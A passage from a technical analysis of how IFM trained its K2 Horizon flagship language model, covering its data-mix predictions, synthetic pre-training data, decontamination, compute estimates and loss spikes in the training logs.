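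The second stage converted losses into benchmark scores. For each benchmark, IFM fitted a linear formula:

$$\text{score} = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j L_j + w_{11} A$$

$L_1$ to $L_{10}$ are the losses on ten validation sets. $A$ is the model's loss on its own answers to the benchmark's questions, an indication of its confidence in those answers that takes little compute to obtain. The fitting method, Lasso, penalises large weights and sets many weights to zero, so only the most useful losses remain in the formula. IFM fitted these formulas on checkpoints of up to 7 billion parameters from earlier experiments with other mixes, then applied them to the losses estimated in the first stage.

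| Average on 13 benchmarks | 1.5B, measured | 3.6B, predicted | 7.0B, predicted | 31.2B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.6 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| SFT-heavy | 40.5 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 55.1 |
| Web-heavy minus SFT-heavy | −3.9 | +2.2 | +2.3 | +2.3 |

The web-heavy mix had the highest overall predicted score at every model size. The math-heavy mix came close, with a predicted score of 56.7 at 31.2 billion parameters, and had the best predicted scores on the two mathematics benchmarks, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The web-heavy mix was ahead on the other 11.

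IFM followed the prediction and trained the four models from 3.7B to 36B-A4B on a variant of the web-heavy mix, with about four percentage points moved from web text to multilingual and math data. The flagship was already training on an earlier mix, so IFM chose the mix for the second half of its run to bring its overall proportions into line with those of the other models.

### How reliable the prediction is

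The largest target model takes about 7,000 times as much compute to train as the largest model in the first stage, so the predictions extrapolate far beyond the experiments. It has about 20 times as many parameters and about 340 times as many training tokens, and training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two.

Two-stage predictions can miss by several points even when they extrapolate much less far. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested them on dense models with up to 6.7 times the computation of the models used for fitting. The average error was 4.4 to 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a formula that predicts scores directly from computation. They attribute the difference to errors in the first stage that grow in the second. IFM's predicted gap is only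 2.3 points, which is smaller than the average two-stage error, but the gap and the ranking of the mixes could still be right if the error affects all mixes equally.

The first stage is probably more reliable. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), formulas fitted on small models also worked well for larger ones. The link from loss to benchmark scores is less dependable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which which of two training datasets looks better depends on the validation text. IFM's ten validation sets reduce this risk but don't remove it.

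IFM's numbers also fit its explanation less well than they first seem to. If web text becomes more useful as models grow, its predicted lead should increase between 3.6 and 31.2 billion parameters, but it stays almost the same. The whole reversal happens between the measured 1.5B models and the predicted 3.6B model, which is only slightly more than twice as large. The number of training tokens also changes between them, so the reversal could come from longer training or be an artefact of predicting scores instead of measuring them.

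There is some evidence for simply trusting small models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, up to 1 billion parameters. The ranking at 150 million parameters picked the better of two datasets at 1 billion about 80% of the time, and none of eight scaling-law methods did better for the same computation. However, the largest runs used 100 billion tokens, so they don't rule out a reversal at 20 trillion. Repeating a run with a different random seed could also change scores, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points on individual benchmarks. Averaging over 13 benchmarks should reduce this noise.

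*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) shows that a minor change in the learning rate of small runs can reverse the ranking of two datasets. A setting that happened to suit one of IFM's mixes better than the others could therefore have distorted both the measured scores and the scaling laws.

Small runs can also point to the wrong data mix because they may see each document in a scarce dataset at most once, while a long run has to go through the dataset several times. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.17-billion-parameter model on a small collection of Wikipedia articles mixed with web text. The best mix was all Wikipedia with a sixteenth of the full token budget, but only 15% Wikipedia with the full budget. When they also shrank the datasets to a sixteenth, so that the short run repeated the articles as often as the full run,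 the short run's best mix was within 10 percentage points of the full run's.

This effect favours the web-heavy mix. IFM lists about 0.75 trillion tokens of SFT and instruction data. Over 20 trillion training tokens, the SFT-heavy mix would need 2.6 trillion tokens of this data, or about three and a half passes through it, compared with about one pass for the web-heavy mix. IFM's small runs were too short to need any repetition, so its scaling laws probably don't account for the harm from repetition. That harm may be small, since earlier work cited by Zhou and colleagues found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as new data.

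Even a correct prediction would be only limited evidence about the flagship. All three target models were dense, while the flagship is an MoE model. The 13 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and short programming problems, but none tests the long agent tasks that IFM designed the flagship for. The later training stages also add a lot of instruction and reasoning data, which could make up for having less of it in pre-training. IFM concluded that the exact mix mattered less than having new and diverse data.

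IFM didn't train any of the mixes it rejected at scale, so nobody knows whether it chose correctly. The check needing the least compute would be to run the two-stage prediction on the 1.5B models, where the measured scores are known. If the prediction also put the web-heavy mix ahead at that size, the reversal would be an artefact of the method. Outsiders could also run the 13 benchmarks on the released checkpoints of the 3.7B, 7B and 32B models from near 20 trillion training tokens. That would test the predicted scores but not the ranking of the mixes, because those models were all trained on nearly the same mix.

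Testing the ranking requires training models on both mixes for much longer than IFM did in its small runs. Training two 1.5B models on a trillion tokens each would take less than 1% of the computation used to pre-train the flagship. IFM's scaling laws could predict whether the web-heavy mix should overtake the SFT-heavy one within a trillion tokens or would need more. For a fair comparison, the experiment would also have to repeat the scarce data as often as a full-length run would.

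## The pre-training data: sources, synthetic text and decontamination

IFM pre-trained the flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases, with 7.05 trillion from one data mix and 8.05 trillion from another. For the second phase, IFM raised the share of web text and replaced some of the source code with synthetic reasoning about code, so that the overall mix would match the one used for the four models from 3.7B to 36B-A4B.

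That target makes a rough estimate of the flagship's reading possible. According to *K2-Horizon*, multilingual text makes up roughly 7% of the four models' mix, two points more than in the web-heavy candidate from the small experiments. That leaves math with about two of the four points that IFM took from web text. If IFM hit its target, the flagship's proportions were approximately these:

| Category | Share | Tokens |
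|---|---|---|
| Web text, including rewritten web pages | 33% | 5.0T |
| Synthetic texts showing planning, reasoning and similar behaviours | 16% | 2.5T |
| Mathematical reasoning | 15% | 2.2T |
| Source code | 13% | 2.0T |
| Reasoning about code | 12% | 1.8T |
| Multilingual text | 7% | 1.1T |
| SFT and other instruction data | 4% | 0.6T |

The behaviour texts, both kinds of reasoning data and the instruction data are nearly all synthetic. Together they make up 47% of the mix, or 10.3 trillion tokens of a 22-trillion-token corpus, which fits IFM's figure of about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. At the same proportions, the flagship was trained on about 7 trillion of these tokens. The web and source code categories also contain a lot of model-generated text. Half a trillion tokens of it would bring the synthetic share of the flagship's pre-training data above 50%, so other models probably generated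 most of that data.

### Web pages, code and other languages

IFM's own web collection extends TxT360, the corpus used for K2-V2, with two more crawls, ClueWeb and HPLT. It also includes Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, patents, legal texts and scientific papers. IFM ranked the curated collections above the crawls and, when a document appeared in several sources, kept the copy from the highest-ranked one.

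IFM then scored 6.75 trillion tokens of this text with three existing classifiers. FineWeb-Edu rates educational value, and the ELI5 classifier favours text that resembles answers on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". PreSelect favours the kind of text on which models with lower prediction error tend to score better on benchmarks. Each classifier puts a document in one of 20 buckets, numbered 0 to 19, and the highest of the three numbers determines the document's quality tier.

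| Tier | Bucket | Tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 980B | 947M |
| Medium-high | 18 | 915B | 771M |
| Medium | 12–17 | 3,278B | 3,323M |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 1,141B | 1,699M |
| Low | 0–6 | 440B | 1,011M |

A document with classifier scores of 19, 6 and 4 lands in the top tier. This keeps specialised text that only one classifier rates well, but a mistake by one classifier can let in a poor document. The training subsets come from the top of the ranking. The two highest tiers hold 1.9 trillion tokens, 28% of the total.

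IFM appended one to five questions about the text itself to each top-tier document of more than 300 words, and a program computed the answers. Examples include how often the letter g occurs, which words appear exactly three times, and which place names are most frequent. IFM describes every answer as exact by construction. That is true of the letter counts, but the answers about verbs, people and places depend on a small language-analysis program that sometimes mislabels words.

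The public datasets are larger than IFM's own top tiers. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC collections supply 5.6 trillion tokens of web data, about three quarters of which language models rephrased, translated or turned into questions and answers. Source code makes up about 3.0 trillion tokens, including 1.8 trillion from RefineCode and 0.7 trillion of synthetic code from NVIDIA. The main public math set, a selection from Nemotron-CC-Math, has only 133 billion tokens.

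The multilingual part contains 753 billion tokens of French and 512 billion of Arabic, which together make up more than two thirds of it. Russian follows with 100 billion and Chinese with 78 billion. IFM also favoured Arabic when building the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Arabic made up 5.9 GB of the 25.2 GB of text used for this, more than any language except English.

All of these figures are for the data IFM prepared, not the data used to train the flagship. For example, IFM prepared 1.86 trillion tokens in the 17 languages, but their 7% share of the flagship's training run is only 1.1 trillion.

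### Solutions to 250 million math problems

IFM started with about 250 million different math problems, the same set it had used for K2-V2's mid-training. Two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solved them and wrote out their reasoning. Each training document consists of the problem, the reasoning and the answer, in that order. IFM discarded solutions that weren't finished within 15,500 tokens, which left 800 billion tokens from Qwen3 and 424 billion from GPT-OSS.

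The reasoning of these models tends to follow one style, so IFM had GPT-OSS rewrite the Qwen3 solutions. One set of rewrites, with 566 billion tokens, is written like a study guide to the methods. The other set, with 1.5 trillion tokens, presents the solutions as debates, interviews and conversations between students or with a teacher. It is larger than the original solutions from both models. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of synthetic data for pre-training at this scale, found that adding conversational text improves performance, but the benefit levels off quickly as its share grows. IFM may therefore have gained less from the later dialogues than from the earlier ones.

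IFM generated another 38 billion tokens by running tutoring sessions between two copies of GPT-OSS. The student got only the problem. The teacher also had the reference answer and instructions never to reveal it, so after a wrong attempt it had to ask questions or point to the faulty step. Unlike ordinary solutions, these documents show a solver responding to feedback. However, there was often little feedback, because teachers accepted between 50% and 80% of first attempts, depending on the settings. The median session had a single student turn.

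The problems are less varied than their number suggests. IFM says that a program generated over 80% of them from templates, which leaves fewer than 50 million others. It noticed this when it sorted the problems by solution length to find the hardest ones. Most of those with the longest solutions asked whether a large number is prime or what its prime factors are. Such questions make up 4% of the collection but account for 59% of the Qwen3 solutions that ran out of tokens and 70% of the GPT-OSS ones. IFM removed the problems about primes from the tutoring sessions but says that the collection could still be much better. It also considers the data effective as it is, because the pre-trained model does well on math benchmarks.

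### Building a programming task

For programming, IFM had no comparable collection of problems, and a language model that gets the same request for a new problem again and again produces similar ones. IFM therefore built every request from three random ingredients:

- a concept, from 1,304 reference implementations of algorithms and data structures
- a snippet of 20 to 30 lines of real Python code, to suggest a setting and style
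- a combination of "diversity knobs", which are settings for things like difficulty, application domain and how precisely to state the task

In an invented example, the concept is topological sorting, which puts items in an order that respects their dependencies, and the snippet comes from a program that processes files in batches. The knobs are set to a debugging task of medium difficulty in logistics, with starter code, phrased as a vague request from a user. GPT-OSS-120B might turn these into a message from a warehouse manager whose script sometimes schedules a delivery before the parts for it have arrived. In a separate step, GPT-OSS gets only this message and writes its reasoning and a corrected script. The message, the reasoning and the corrected script together make one training document.

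Twelve of the knobs are on-off switches, which alone allow 4,096 combinations. The choice of 90 application domains raises that to about 370,000, and the remaining knobs raise it to 50.3 million. Multiplying by the 1,304 concepts gives 66 billion possible requests, before counting the snippets.

IFM went through 57 million Python files five times, wrote one task per file each time, and had 259 million tasks left after filtering. For pre-training, it kept 101 million solutions of up to 15,500 tokens each, totaling 761 billion tokens, and saved 24 million longer solutions for mid-training. It also prepared 790 billion tokens of tasks and answers without the reasoning.

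On average, two tasks about the same concept share only 1% of their five-word sequences, so near-copies should be rare. But GPT-OSS generated all the tasks, and it ended 73% of them with "Good luck!", often followed by a rocket emoji. IFM deleted these sign-offs, but subtler repeated patterns would be much harder to spot.

### Texts grounded in search results

The largest synthetic set contains 3.18 trillion tokens of text that demonstrates behaviours such as planning within a budget or reasoning from first principles. IFM considers such text rare on the web.

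The pipeline began with questions from Quora and Natural Questions, a public set of search queries. A language model wrote five deeper follow-up questions for each, about 6 million in total. IFM then looked up each question in Search360, its search index of 994 million documents from its own top web tier and the Nemotron collections. The index contains a numerical summary of every 128-token passage, and the search returns the documents whose passages best match the question. GPT-OSS-120B received the question, a template and the top eight documents, and wrote a text that had to draw on the documents. IFM discarded the model's reasoning, which it had kept in the math and code data.

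| Family | Example templates | Texts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Counterfactuals, game theory | 502M | 1,324B |
| Planning | Timelines, resource budgets | 290M | 898B |
| General | Legal memo, lesson plan | 207M | 630B |
| Data science | A/B testing, forecasting | 123M | 335B |

The set contains 1.1 billion texts made from 6 million questions, so each question was used for almost 190 texts on average. The variety comes mostly from the templates, which include 58 genres and 47 modes of reasoning, and much less from the subjects. The retrieved documents give each text some factual basis, but a research abstract written to a template may still describe a study that nobody carried out.

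*BeyondWeb* lends some support to IFM's approach. It found that synthetic data helps much more when it fills gaps in web text, and that generating it in diverse ways is critical in very long training runs.

IFM's SFT data consists of two smaller sets totaling 124 billion tokens. One contains answers to instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The other contains conversations from the K2-V2 fine-tuning data, which IFM formatted in many ways, from plain role labels to screenplays, so that the model wouldn't memorize a single template.

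### Measuring diversity by compression

Nobody can read a trillion tokens to see whether they are repetitive, so IFM wrote a compression program, WZIP, to estimate it. Like other compressors, WZIP replaces a string that has occurred before with a short reference to the earlier copy. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{bytes before compression}}{\text{bytes after compression}}$$

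If 1,000 MB of data compresses to 250 MB, the compression ratio is 4. A repetitive corpus has a higher ratio, which keeps rising as documents are added because each new one repeats something in the earlier ones. The ratio grows only slowly for natural web text and code.

Text from an early version of the behaviour pipeline, which lacked search results and diversity knobs, compressed clearly better than natural text. Text from the final version nearly follows the curve for natural data. This is good evidence that IFM got rid of repeated wording, at least in the reasoning texts it measured. It is weak evidence about repeated ideas, because a hundred different explanations of the same argument would compress about as badly as a hundred explanations of different arguments. IFM therefore treats the compression ratio as a measure of textual redundancy that complements other checks.

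### Why IFM kept the wrong answers

IFM didn't check most of this material. It never compared the math solutions with reference answers or ran the generated programs. The main exception in pre-training is the set of instructions with checkable requirements, where a program tested every answer and IFM kept only those that met all of them. (In the tutoring sessions, the teacher did the checking.)

The reason has to do with how pre-training works. The model learns by reducing its total prediction error over all the tokens in a document:

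$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Each token $x_t$ is a separate training example, with the preceding text as the input and the token as the label. If a document says that 2 + 2 = 5, the 5 is one wrong label, but the tokens around it are still useful. A long solution with a wrong result can contain thousands of tokens of valid steps, notation and technique. A strict correctness filter would discard them all and make the data less diverse. IFM did remove documents with defects that spoil many tokens, such as endless loops and answers that break off.

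The argument is sound as long as the mistakes differ from one another. If 80% of the solutions to some type of problem are right and the wrong answers vary, a model trained on them still assigns the highest probability to the right answer. But if GPT-OSS usually makes the *same* mistake on that type of problem, the wrong answer becomes the most likely one, and more data of the same kind only reinforces it. Having a second model solve the math problems reduces this risk, but the programming solutions all came from GPT-OSS.

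An early mistake can also affect many later tokens. If a solver drops a minus sign in the second line, every later line may follow correctly from a wrong premise. The model is then trained on thousands of tokens that continue from the error without correcting it.

IFM doesn't report how many of the solutions are wrong. One hint is that 20% to 50% of first attempts in the tutoring sessions failed to convince a teacher who had the reference answer. But those problems were some of the hardest, the student reasoned at low or medium effort, and IFM hasn't checked how often the teachers rejected correct work. The error rate for the whole collection is probably much lower. Many of the template problems would also be easy to check. For example, a short program can test whether a number is prime.

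Most of the outside experiments fit IFM's view, but they concern fine-tuning, where a model has already learned most of what it knows:

- *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned models on reasoning from a stronger model that had ended in wrong answers. They could do better than models fine-tuned on correct solutions written by people. The explanation offered is that the synthetic text was closer to what the models would have written themselves, which is a different reason from IFM's.
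- In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on 1,000 reasoning traces worked better than training on only the 421 with correct answers. The filter had removed most of the long, exploratory attempts at difficult problems, which supports IFM's point about diversity. However, the unfiltered set was also more than twice as large.
- *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing incorrect examples, or replacing them with correct ones, made very little difference.
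- *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained agents to work in a terminal, with and without the attempts that had failed a check. On one set of tasks the filter hardly mattered (56.4 with it, 56.0 without). On a harder set, the agents scored 55.4 with the filter and 53.2 without, even though it had removed half of the data. The uncertainty on each score is between 2.1 and 3.3 points, so the second difference could be chance too.

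Checking the final answer wouldn't guarantee clean reasoning either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used generated grade-school problems in which a program can check every step. The model's reasoning was invalid in 0.5% of its correct answers to problems with 15 operations, and in 31.6% with 23 operations. Automatic checkers can also reject a right answer because it has an unexpected form (*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, 2026). A filter would therefore have removed some good documents from IFM's data and still let some bad reasoning through.

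IFM reports no pre-training run that compares filtered with unfiltered data, so the question remains open for that stage. Keeping the wrong answers was probably a reasonable choice for a corpus meant mainly to provide breadth. In the last phase of fine-tuning, however, IFM went back to using only trajectories with correct results.

### Removing benchmark questions

If a benchmark's questions are in a model's training data, the model's score on that benchmark will be too high. The questions can get into a corpus through web pages that quote them or synthetic data based on them. IFM searched for them with a modified version of decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI.

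The tool indexes every eight-token sequence in the benchmark questions and searches the training documents for them. When it finds a match, it extends the match token by token in both texts and scores the overlap. Rare sequences count for more than common ones, and short questions need a closer match. IFM deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher, including any text unrelated to the benchmark.

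This removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches, since one document can match several questions. MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad tests of academic knowledge, account for 84.6% of these matches. Two datasets that IFM was still cleaning when it compiled these figures add 8,462 documents. In most datasets, at most 0.01% of documents were contaminated. Four datasets supplied about two thirds of the deletions. One of them was the behaviour texts about data science, so synthetic text can evidently contain benchmark questions almost word for word.

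IFM acknowledges that the method finds copies but not paraphrases or translations. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for this kind of contamination in the training data of Olmo, another fully open model. In every training dataset it examined, it found questions with the same meaning as those in MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Standard decontamination methods removed few of them. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 benchmark questions for which a search found a match only when it allowed for different wording.

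K2 Horizon may be more exposed to benchmark contamination than most models because IFM relied so heavily on rewriting to make its data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that synthetic and distilled data can preserve the substance of a benchmark question after every exact copy is gone. IFM found 1,462 documents that matched questions from the MATH-500 benchmark. If some of those questions were among the 250 million problems, GPT-OSS may have turned their solutions into study guides and dialogues that no longer share eight tokens in a row with the original. Nobody has measured how often that happened, but IFM has released the math data, so outsiders could search for such cases.

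The clean-up also covered only one of the 17 benchmarks in IFM's main comparison of the flagship with its rivals. IFM scanned the data for all 208 benchmarks in its registry but limited removal to 18, mostly older tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems. Of these 18, only GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, is in the main comparison, and IFM found no matches for it. IFM reports neither matches nor removals for the other 16 benchmarks in the comparison, which include Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode, BrowseComp and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

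Those scores aren't necessarily inflated. Many of the 16 are agent tasks, in which the model has to act in a simulated environment, and training on the task description helps less there than training on a quiz question. Contamination is a more serious possibility for benchmarks with fixed questions and short answers, such as Humanity's Last Exam. IFM also doesn't say whether it finished the clean-up before the flagship's training began, so the public cleaned files may differ slightly from the data used to train the flagship.

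## The training logs: 15 trillion tokens, loss spikes and longer context

IFM pre-trained the flagship in 450,000 steps, each on a batch of about 34 million tokens. The logs record the loss, the model's average prediction error per token, at every step. *K2-Horizon* uses them to reconstruct the run, including stretches of training that IFM later discarded.

### Two phases of pre-training

Phase 1 lasted 210,000 steps and covered 7.05 trillion tokens. The learning rate rose to its peak over the first 4,500 steps, then stayed there. Phase 2 continued from the same weights for 240,000 steps and 8.05 trillion tokens, on the new data mix.

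IFM carried only the weights into phase 2 and discarded the optimizer's state. The optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to scale each adjustment. One is an average of the weight's recent gradients, which indicate how to change the weight to reduce the error, and the other is an average of their squares. Without these averages, the first adjustments could have been badly scaled, so IFM cut the learning rate to a ten-thousandth of its peak and raised it again over 1,000 steps. Discarding the averages probably did little harm, because with IFM's settings they mostly reflect the last 10 to 20 steps.

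The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of phase 1 and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2. It had fallen to 1.01 by step 50,000 and averaged 0.98 over the last 1,000 steps of pre-training, which was still higher than at the end of phase 1. The higher loss doesn't mean the model got worse, because loss also depends on the text, and phase 2 had more web text and less source code. Code is usually easier to predict because it has fixed syntax and repeats the same names.

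The timing of the jump supports this explanation. During the first 100 steps of phase 2, the learning rate was at most a tenth of its peak, so the weights can't have changed much, and most of the increase must come from the new data. To find out how much the model improved in phase 2, one would have to test checkpoints from both phases on the same text.

### Averaging instead of a falling learning rate

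Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. At a high rate, the weights keep jumping around a good solution, and smaller adjustments let them settle. IFM kept the flagship's rate at its peak until the last step and then averaged the weights of four late checkpoints:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\theta_{235{,}500} + \theta_{237{,}000} + \theta_{238{,}500} + \theta_{240{,}000}\right)$$

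The subscripts are step numbers in phase 2. Each checkpoint deviates from the good solution in a somewhat different direction, so averaging cancels part of the error. If the four errors were independent, the average would have half the error of a single checkpoint. The checkpoints are only 1,500 steps apart, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

Mid-training started from this average and also included an ordinary learning-rate decay. IFM raised the rate back to its peak at the start of the first stage, then lowered it steadily to 10% of the peak.

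### How much computation the run took

A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per active parameter per token. The model needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to use a parameter, and about four more to work out how to adjust it. For the flagship's pre-training, that gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (23.59 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.10 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{24}$$

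Mid-training adds another 1.91 trillion tokens and brings the estimated training compute to about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs. The estimate depends on the active parameter count, and using the 26.67 billion that vLLM lists raises it to $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs.

The rule also leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with each other in attention. In the flagship, each pair of tokens requires about 4.5 million operations during training (4 × 6,144 per layer, times 61 layers, times three for the forward and backward passes). With an 8K context, a token attends to about 4,000 earlier tokens on average, which adds 13% to the estimate. With a 512K context, it attends to about 262,000, and attention takes eight times as much computation as everything else. If every training sequence were one continuous document, attention would raise the total to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.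 The real figure is probably lower, since developers often pack several shorter documents into a sequence and block attention between them.

Closed models appear to use much more training compute. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The estimate for the flagship is about a fortieth of that number, but Anthropic said that many of its models used considerably less than $10^{26}$. Anthropic's figure also includes post-training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out on the forum LessWrong, while the estimate for the flagship doesn't. And because the statement covers only most of the 2026 models, Anthropic's largest may have used more than $10^{26}$.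 How the flagship compares with any particular Claude model is therefore unknown.

The flagship would fall below even the stricter threshold that Anthropic now favours. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June the company has recommended regulating large developers' models trained with $10^{25}$ operations or more, a tenth of the earlier threshold.

### The hardware

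IFM trained on servers with eight H200 GPUs each. It lists the servers' processors and network cards but doesn't say how many servers the flagship used. As an illustration, if each GPU ran at 300 trillion operations per second, roughly 30% of its theoretical peak, $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations would take about 93,000 GPU-days, or three months on 1,000 GPUs. Post-training took 13.3 days, with 8.6 days for fine-tuning and 4.7 for reinforcement learning.

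Training needs far more memory than running the finished model. IFM kept a four-byte copy of each weight. If AdamW's two averages also take four bytes each, the weights and averages together need 4.55 TB, which would fill 33 H200s before they process any text. So IFM's software divides the weights and averages among all the GPUs, and each GPU fetches the rest of a layer only when it needs it. The eight GPUs in each server also share the work within a layer, which keeps the constant traffic between experts on the server's fast internal connections.

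### What counts as a loss spike

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss. Spikes are common in large training runs and often disappear after a few steps, but some of them ruin the model. IFM identifies them with a score that compares the loss with its recent history:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\ \text{MAD}_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, and $m_t$ is the median loss over a preceding window spanning 1% of the run. $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance between the loss and its rolling median in that window. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. A few extreme values hardly move a median, so a spike doesn't distort the baseline used to measure it.

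An episode starts when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends once it has stayed below 2 for three consecutive steps. In one example from phase 1, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, giving a $z_t$ of about 15, and training continued unaffected. One unit of $z_t$ corresponded to about 0.012 in loss, so a rise of only 0.06 was enough to count as a spike.

Another spike in phase 1, at step 84,114, was much worse. The loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. More than 400 steps after the spike began, it still hadn't recovered. IFM went back to step 82,001 and trained the same stretch again, this time without a spike.

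IFM saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. It calls a return to the latest checkpoint a restart and a return to an earlier one a rollback. Going back separates the accepted history, the sequence of steps that led to the final model, from the erased branches, the attempts that IFM abandoned.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spike episodes in the accepted history | 83 | 71 |
| Spike episodes on erased branches | 184 | 38 |
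| Share of episodes erased | 69% | 35% |
| Rollbacks | 29 | 11 |
| Deepest rollback | 4,217 steps | 3,761 steps |

Of the 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike. The largest rollback discarded about 141 billion tokens of training, or 2% of phase 1. Half of the phase 1 spikes in the training history that was kept lasted four steps or fewer, but the median peak score across all of these spikes was about 17 and the highest was about 950.

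The flagship was the least stable of the six models by IFM's count, with 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps in phase 1 and 4.6 in phase 2. The 7B had 3.9, and the other four had at most 1.2.

### Stuck near step 199,500

A monitoring program handled most spikes without human help. Every 30 minutes, it checked the last 35 minutes of losses for ten consecutive steps above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it stopped the run and resumed from the last checkpoint before the spike. Smaller jumps only triggered a notification. These limits suit phase 1, but the loss in phase 2 was normally above 0.97, so IFM presumably raised them.

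Late in phase 1, restarting from a checkpoint stopped fixing the loss spikes. Near step 199,555, the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, which is worse than the 12.4 a model would get by assigning equal probability to all 250,624 tokens in the vocabulary. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss soon spiked again. Of ten attempts from that checkpoint, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps.

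IFM's engineers then went back further, to step 196,000. The new attempt passed the difficult point without a spike, and so did four later restarts from its checkpoint at step 199,500. But more spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The monitor resumed training from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got the run past this stretch.

The monitor can resume from the same checkpoint any number of times. IFM says it left out a limit on purpose, because repeated failures at one step are a sign to engineers that the checkpoint itself may be the problem. That may be so, but forty failed attempts are a wasteful way to find out, and a program that alerted someone after the third would have served the same purpose.

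This stretch also affects how to read the table above, because IFM counts a spike again each time a replay runs into it. A few difficult places may therefore account for many of the 184 erased episodes. The two phases are much more alike in the accepted history, with one episode per 2,500 steps in phase 1 and one per 3,400 in phase 2.

### Little warning from the gradients

The gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the adjustment computed from the current batch, is an obvious candidate for an early warning of a loss spike. IFM modelled the chance of a spike starting at a given step from the gradient norm over the preceding steps, allowing for how recent and frequent earlier spikes and restarts were.

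The norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. When its logarithm was one standard deviation higher over those steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. The norm 11 to 100 steps before a spike added no measurable predictive power. IFM suspects that the late rise is the beginning of the spike itself.

Even a real signal of this size would have little practical use. Spikes began at roughly one step in 800 in phase 1, counting the erased branches. At two standard deviations above normal, the odds of a spike starting would be about 3.6 times as high, but the chance at any one step would still be less than 0.5%, so nearly every alarm would be false.

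IFM also scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1 to limit the damage that a single batch could do. It did this at about 1.5% of steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2, but this didn't prevent the spikes.

### What caused the spikes

The replays near step 199,500 show that one bad batch of text wasn't enough to cause the spike, assuming each replay read the same batches in the same order. The attempt from step 196,000 went through the same text without trouble. The state of the model and optimizer at the first checkpoint must have mattered too, but it didn't completely determine the outcome, since one of the six attempts got through. Small rounding differences between runs on many GPUs could explain that.

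Two pairs of smaller models show that how often a model spikes clearly depends on much more than its data. The 7B and the 32B read the same batches at every step, as did the 3.7B and the 36B-A4B. Including erased branches, the 7B had 509 spike episodes and the 32B had 105, while the 3.7B had 226 and the 36B-A4B had 33. Some batches may still be more likely than others to cause spikes.

IFM hypothesizes that a constant high learning rate lets spikes continue late into training. In K2-V2, where the rate fell throughout training, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of the run. So did 91% of those in the 0.9B, the only K2 Horizon model with a falling rate in pre-training. In the flagship, which stayed at its peak rate, 49% of the spike episodes in phase 1 and 62% in phase 2 came in the first 40% of the phase. This fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't explain why the flagship had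 so many spikes, because the 36B-A4B also kept a constant rate and was among the most stable models.

The missing grouped RMSNorm is another possible cause. IFM says this component, which the 36B-A4B has, makes training much more stable. But the 7B also has it, and IFM still had to roll that model back 43 times, once by 22,124 steps.

The flagship differs from the other models in size, width, batch size and data, so comparing their logs can't separate these causes. Separating them would take repeated runs from the same checkpoint, changing one setting at a time. LLM360 made such work easier for an earlier K2 model by releasing the checkpoints from two major spikes, each with a normal checkpoint from the same point. For the flagship, the obvious place to start would be the checkpoint at step 199,500, but IFM deleted most of its checkpoints over time and usually kept only one every 5,000 steps.

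Benchmark scores sometimes dropped sharply without any noticeable change in the loss. In the last stage of mid-training, the flagship's scores on BBH (reasoning puzzles) and MBPP (short Python problems) fell at one checkpoint and recovered by the next. The 3.7B model once lost about 28 points on MMLU-Pro in the same way. IFM does not explain these drops.

### From 8K to 512K tokens of context

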